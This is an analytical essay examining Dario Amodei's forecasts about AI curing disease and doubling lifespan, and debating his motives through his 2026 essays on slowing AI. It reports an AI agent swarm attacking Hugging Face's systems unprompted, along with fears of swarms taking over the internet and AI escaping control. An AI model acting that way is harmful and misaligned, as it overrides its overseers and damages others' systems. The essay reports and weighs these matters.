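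He has since repeated the one-year estimate in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats so reliably that 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are now in late-stage development. Companies have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are fairly rare, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

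Teslo shows that trials can be slow even when a drug works reliably, but the osteoporosis drugs are nowhere near powerful enough to show that extremely powerful drugs would also be slow to test. Some waiting is still unavoidable. The vaccine trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus, whereas a trial of a drug against ageing might have to follow people for decades.

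Researchers could shorten the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as a chemical in the blood that reliably predicts later illness. Amodei guesses that reliable markers of ageing may be what the field needs most. Teslo also wants more such markers, but she describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials, where the main obstacles were scattered data, weak funding and slow regulation. AI could help find new markers, but Transformer points out that it would need data from human trials.

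In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks regulators to prepare for treatments "that work really well out of the blue" and not to be too sceptical of them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) also says the American drug regulator should adapt, but insists that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is not evidence that a drug helps patients. Faster approval can remove paperwork and duplicated reviews, but doctors still can't learn in one year what a drug does to people over ten.

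### Cancer, income and lifespan

Amodei also extrapolates from the fall in cancer death rates, which he gives as about 2% a year. He writes that this puts medicine on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that rate, about 22% of today's death rate would remain in 2100, so "most" is fair for deaths. But a 95% cut, which he says AI could achieve, would take about 148 years, well beyond the 50 to 100 years of progress he wants to compress. Even at ten times the speed, it would take about 15 years. The trend also covers only deaths, while he predicts an equal fall in new cases.

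His dream scenario for sub-Saharan Africa has a similar problem. Ten years of 20% growth would bring income per person to about $12,400, close to China's level when he wrote, but only if the population stayed the same. His 20% is growth in the whole economy, and the region's population is growing. If the population grows by 2.5% a year, income per person reaches only about $9,700.

The lifespan extrapolation is the weakest. Amodei calls a doubling to 150 "on trend" with the 20th century's rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75. That rise wasn't quite a doubling. Repeating it in proportion gives about 140, and adding another 35 years gives only 110. More importantly, life expectancy rose largely because fewer children died. Suppose 30 babies in every 100 die at birth and the other 70 live to 65. Life expectancy is then about 45. If doctors save those 30 and they also live to 65,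 life expectancy rises to 65, even though adults live no longer than before.

Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing will take different methods from preventing early deaths, most of which were in childhood. In a footnote he replies that smooth trends in anything complex come from adding up very different components, so science would probably find some way to continue this one. That is a reasonable argument for a trend that is still going, but the rise in life expectancy had been slowing for decades.

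### The evidence on ageing

The epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published the main evidence for the slowdown in *Nature Aging* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. For most of the 20th century, life expectancy in rich countries had risen by about three years a decade, a pace the researchers call "radical life extension". They found that gains had since slowed in almost all the places they studied. UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* puts the average gain in the longest-living populations at six and a half years since 1990.

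Further gains in life expectancy also get harder. The longevity site Lifespan.io reports in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20% cut in deaths from all causes. On average, the researchers expect 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys in these populations to reach 100. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death. Amodei predicts something close to that, so his cures, if they all came true, might raise life expectancy to about 110. The other 40 years needed to reach 150 would have to come from slowing ageing itself.

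José Andrade and colleagues found the same slowdown in a later study of 23 rich countries, which used six forecasting methods to estimate how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live. According to the Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025), life expectancy used to rise by about five and a half months with each birth year, and now rises by two and a half to three and a half months. The researchers attribute the slowdown largely to how few young children now die. Doubling the forecast improvement in adult survival wouldn't restore the old pace.

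These studies describe a world without drugs that slow ageing, whereas Amodei predicts that AI will help to invent them. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for life extension, makes this objection to Olshansky in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* He accepts the data but sees no basis for calling the necessary breakthroughs implausible. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", as UIC Today reports, and wants more research on ageing. The biologist Steven Austad bet him in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150, and Austad says the study changes nothing about the bet. He thinks he probably needs a breakthrough by about 2050 to win.

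The slowdown removes the trend as a reason to believe Amodei's prediction, though it doesn't refute it. His remaining evidence is biological. He says that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that people can. The rats are better evidence, but they live for only about three years, so researchers can see the result of a lifespan experiment much sooner than they could with people.

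Amodei admits that people might not know within the 5 to 10 years he forecasts whether lifespan has doubled. A treatment that greatly slowed ageing should soon reduce deaths among 80-year-olds, which would provide a partial check. But nobody has lived past 122, so doctors would have no death rates for people aged 130 or 140.

### The record so far

As of December 2026, AI systems meet part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. They prove famous open theorems, his first example of what powerful AI could do, and can carry out long computer tasks on their own. They don't yet do a biologist's whole job better than the best biologists. In June, Amodei still treated powerful AI as a future development, so his 5 to 10 years have not started, and slow progress in medicine today doesn't count against his forecast.

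Progress has been slow so far. Transformer reports that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market, and quotes Amodei's admission that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". One encouraging result came in 2025 from rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial was small and short, and the drug still needs a larger one.

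AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker*, an independent website, tries to score the whole essay. On 30 November 2026 it put the world 18% of the way to the future Amodei describes. The figure is the average of 18 scores, including 31% for infectious disease and 10% for lifespan. Each week an AI model checks the news against the site's rules. A score can rise only if AI played a direct part and there is solid evidence, such as a regulator's decision, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. That week the infectious disease score fell two points because the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles-free status. The site calls its scores a judgment, "not a measurement", and some concern things Amodei never predicted. Its 5% for economic growth, for example, is progress towards the 20% a year that he called a dream scenario.

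## Amodei's later statements and the question of his aims

Nobody can observe Amodei's motives directly, but different motives should lead him to act differently. If he wants cures for ordinary humanitarian reasons, he should accept delays when speed endangers people. If he mainly wants to make money, he should avoid frightening customers and inviting regulation, unless doing so is profitable in some other way. Religious hope is harder to detect, because religious people also do humanitarian work such as building hospitals. The clearest signs would be a trust in AI that persists whatever the evidence, or a wish to be ruled by something higher than human beings.

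Motives can also be mixed, and a solemn tone proves little, since many secular politicians sound like preachers. The most useful evidence is what Amodei has said or done to his own disadvantage, and whether he changes his mind.

### "The Adolescence of Technology"

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay about the dangers of powerful AI. He advises readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both believing that catastrophe is inevitable and thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He had made much the same complaint in 2024 about people who talk of AI as salvation.

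Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, objects that this label dismisses people who were speaking plainly about danger. He has a point, because anyone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone will sound apocalyptic, however good their reasons. Amodei does say that many people have thought soberly about the risks for years. But he offers only tone and demands as ways to tell them from the others, and he would not want readers to judge his own predictions about cancer by the tone of his last page.

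In January, Amodei himself used elevated language, writing that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which will test what kind of species it is. Anthropologists use "rite of passage" for baptisms and initiations, but people also use it for leaving home, and the essay's title suggests that he means growing up. "Inevitable" is the word closest to eschatology, but Amodei applies it only to the test, and he calls it "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough to pass. In the Christian Last Judgment, by contrast, God's victory is certain, though individuals may be lost.

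He also writes, "I believe deeply in our ability to prevail", and appeals to humanity's spirit and nobility. This is a kind of faith, since he offers it as a conviction rather than a conclusion. But it is faith in people, which fits badly with Albert Wenger's view that Amodei longs to submit to gods.

Mowshowitz mocks this confidence in his review. He compares Amodei's strategy to the last-minute escapes of Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer, then notes that Amodei runs a company called Anthropic. The pun is on anthropic reasoning, which concerns how observers should account for their own existence when drawing conclusions. People can only look back on a past in which humanity survived, so survival may look easier than it is. This is a good reason to doubt Amodei's optimism, but many people without any religious hope share that optimism.

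### His reasons for wanting cures

Amodei has given personal reasons for his interest in medicine. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that he says nobody could have treated even fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that he became a biologist hoping to find better treatments, including for diseases that had affected him and his family. He moved into AI because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work.

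These experiences are enough to explain why someone would want cures urgently. Many people who lose a parent to a disease go into medicine or raise money for research, and we can understand their motives without a theory of religion. In these passages Amodei talks about diseases and treatments and says nothing about wanting to escape death himself. He still comes closest to that subject in the 2024 essay's paragraph on escape velocity, which is about everyone alive today.

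In September he also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which means between 2031 and 2036, the same years he gave in 2024 for an aggressive timeline. Prophets often move the date when their predictions fail. Amodei hasn't moved his so far, though two years is a short time.

### Slowing down

In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. By September he was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

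Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (*recursive self-improvement*). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems safer could greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn as little from the weak models of that time as a psychologist could from bacteria.

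Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI down within eight months, and he named the events that changed it. This is better evidence that his hope is not religious than any of his disclaimers. By his own reckoning, if AI can cure most major diseases, each year of delay also means that some people die as his father did, just before a cure. He is weighing the cures against other things, as a drug regulator does.

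Religious hope can also involve a willingness to wait, however. Early Christians had to explain why Christ had not yet returned, and the Second Letter of Peter says that God is giving people time to repent. Amodei still has a destination in mind too. In November he described AI as a journey that had reached its "most treacherous stretch", where people must slow down to navigate safely. But his call for delay shows that he thinks people control the speed and could still fail to arrive.

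How long he is willing to wait also matters. In the November essay he proposed a law barring companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend. Until such a law took effect, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company could lengthen this wait over time. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January.

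The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day offer is so small that it nearly leaves him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape human control, in which case six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 more days. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop the car. He now thinks he should have written that the driver slows to 85. Häggström grants that Amodei wants the law to require longer waits, but finds it inexcusable that Amodei won't adopt them unless his competitors do. In Häggström's view, people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

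Even 84 days may be an overestimate, because Häggström assumes that research stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei said would help.

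Häggström is right that the wait is nearly trivial as a safety measure. It is also weak evidence about Amodei's motives, because a believer, a businessman or a doctor could accept a 14-day delay. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives a longer delay for pretraining, at least six weeks, but also relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price doesn't prove much, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a great sacrifice.

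Amodei also writes that he believes people can build AI safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A person with an unshakeable faith wouldn't say that, though Amodei doesn't say what evidence would convince him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to set an example. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

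Of Amodei's beliefs, this one probably looks most like faith, because so much depends on it and he defends it so briefly. But his career of more than a decade may explain it, since people often believe what their careers require.

### "Utopia ruled by god in a box"

Five days before the November essay, the news site Axios started a dispute about whether Amodei wants AI to rule. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that superintelligent AI should be given some power over decisions. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees think that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. For example, they say people should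 drive much less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

Mills also mentioned a "product vision slide" that had come to light in litigation. It described the better future Anthropic hoped to bring about as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

No phrase in the debate suits the salvation reading better. But the slide's author, exact date and audience are unknown. Mills dates it to "several years ago" and does not name the court case. No public evidence shows that Amodei wrote, approved or saw the slide. Its tone is also uncertain. Researchers have long used "boxing" to mean confining a powerful AI so that it can affect the world only through the people who guard it. A god in a box would therefore be a prisoner, which fits poorly with the idea of a god ruling a utopia. The phrase could be a joke, a clumsy summary of a serious idea, or both. Until somebody identifies the author, the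 slide shows that at least one person connected with Anthropic once described its aims in these words, but it is almost no evidence of Amodei's own aims.

Amodei's own statements are better evidence of his aims. Mills quotes a passage from the 2024 essay where Amodei suggests that AI systems might distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Amodei presents this as only one of several possible economies, and says the AI systems' judgment would ultimately derive from human values. He says that all of these economies have many possible problems, and that nobody can know which would work without a lot of experimenting.

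Other remarks that Mills collected are less tentative. In February 2026 Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which someone who longed for a wise ruler would find hard to accept.

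Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern people, which he called "a terrible idea", and letting it complete particular tasks. He described his view of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish as "mixed". He thought some uses might have to slow down or stop to give people time to adapt to losing their jobs. He also accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage. Anthropic's spokesperson had already told Axios that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

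The distinction accounts for most of the quotations. A self-driving car, for example, makes life-critical decisions without governing anybody. But it doesn't account for the passage about an economy in which AIs distribute resources, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. If Amodei now thinks AI government is a terrible idea, he should probably take that economy off his list or explain who could overrule its decisions.

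A harder problem is the combined effect of handing many tasks to AI. If AI systems run most laboratories, companies and armies, voters may keep their legal authority but have no practical way to use it. Amodei's willingness to slow some uses down suggests that he sees this danger, but the distinction alone isn't enough to decide where to stop.

The dispute also blurred the difference between expecting a handover and wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and added, "People don't always think it's good." Some of them went into the field because they dread a handover.

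### The commercial explanation

Kate Aronoff offers a rival explanation in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*. She argues that describing AI as god-like helps a chief executive who wants to write his own rules. Lawmakers who believe a company is building something almost divine may leave the decisions to the few people who claim to understand it.

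Amodei has a lot to gain. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. At the opening price, the founders were worth an average of $26.7 billion on paper, according to d'Ancona (2026) in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*. Amodei also drafts rules. He published a framework for regulating AI in June, the month Anthropic filed a draft for the share sale, and proposed five principles for a law in November. A lawsuit even claims that the slowdown is illegal coordination between the leading AI companies, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

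The content of Amodei's proposals fits Aronoff's explanation less well. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. In June he was willing to let a federal law override state laws on the specific safety matters it covered. By November, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He also wrote that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that wanted to write its own rules would presumably ask for that protection. But strict rules might still suit Anthropic, because large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than small rivals.

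Amodei's warnings about his own product are the hardest evidence to square with the commercial explanation. Its defenders can reply that the warnings are also advertising, because a machine powerful enough to destroy the world would also be capable of useful work, such as writing software for customers. There is some truth in this, but if both promises and warnings count as advertising, nothing Amodei says in public could count against the explanation, so his private statements are a better test.

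In 2022, before Anthropic had released Claude to the public, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that he saw a "20 to 30 percent chance" of AI destroying or permanently stunting humanity. The memo came out in court records, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which quotes The Washington Post. He has since put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. His public warnings therefore match what he told his staff when Anthropic had no customers to impress. This is strong evidence that he means what he says about the danger, although a memo can also serve to inspire employees.

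He has also turned down favourable publicity. At a private meeting earlier in 2026, a company director suggested a campaign about AI's promise in areas such as drug discovery, like those Microsoft and Facebook might have run in their day. Amodei refused immediately, saying that this time the survival of humanity was at stake. The news site The Information reported the story, which is cited here from a Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. Refusing the director's campaign would be odd if Amodei had written "Machines of Loving Grace" mainly as promotion.

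The same report quotes an Anthropic investor who considers Amodei more of a religious leader than a chief executive. Employees jokingly call his twice-monthly talks "Dario Vision Quests", and according to Slashdot, one hiring manager described the company's culture interview as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". These remarks describe how he leads and how devoted his staff are, and plenty of start-ups with ordinary products, such as office software, have inspired similar jokes. According to 凤凰网, other investors complained that Amodei doesn't seem to listen even to experienced leaders in the technology industry, which doesn't support the commercial explanation.

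The financial evidence doesn't establish Amodei's aims either. According to d'Ancona, who is hostile to the company, the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They would still have more than $5 billion each on average, and they might not follow through on the pledge. But people who mainly wanted wealth would be unlikely to promise to give most of it away.

A desire for influence fits the record better than a desire for money, and it doesn't require Amodei to be insincere. In the Post's report, as quoted by Slashdot, a former employee described a pervasive belief at Anthropic that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". Someone who believes that can be honest about the danger, want the cures for his father's sake, and still ask the world to trust him with a great deal of power.
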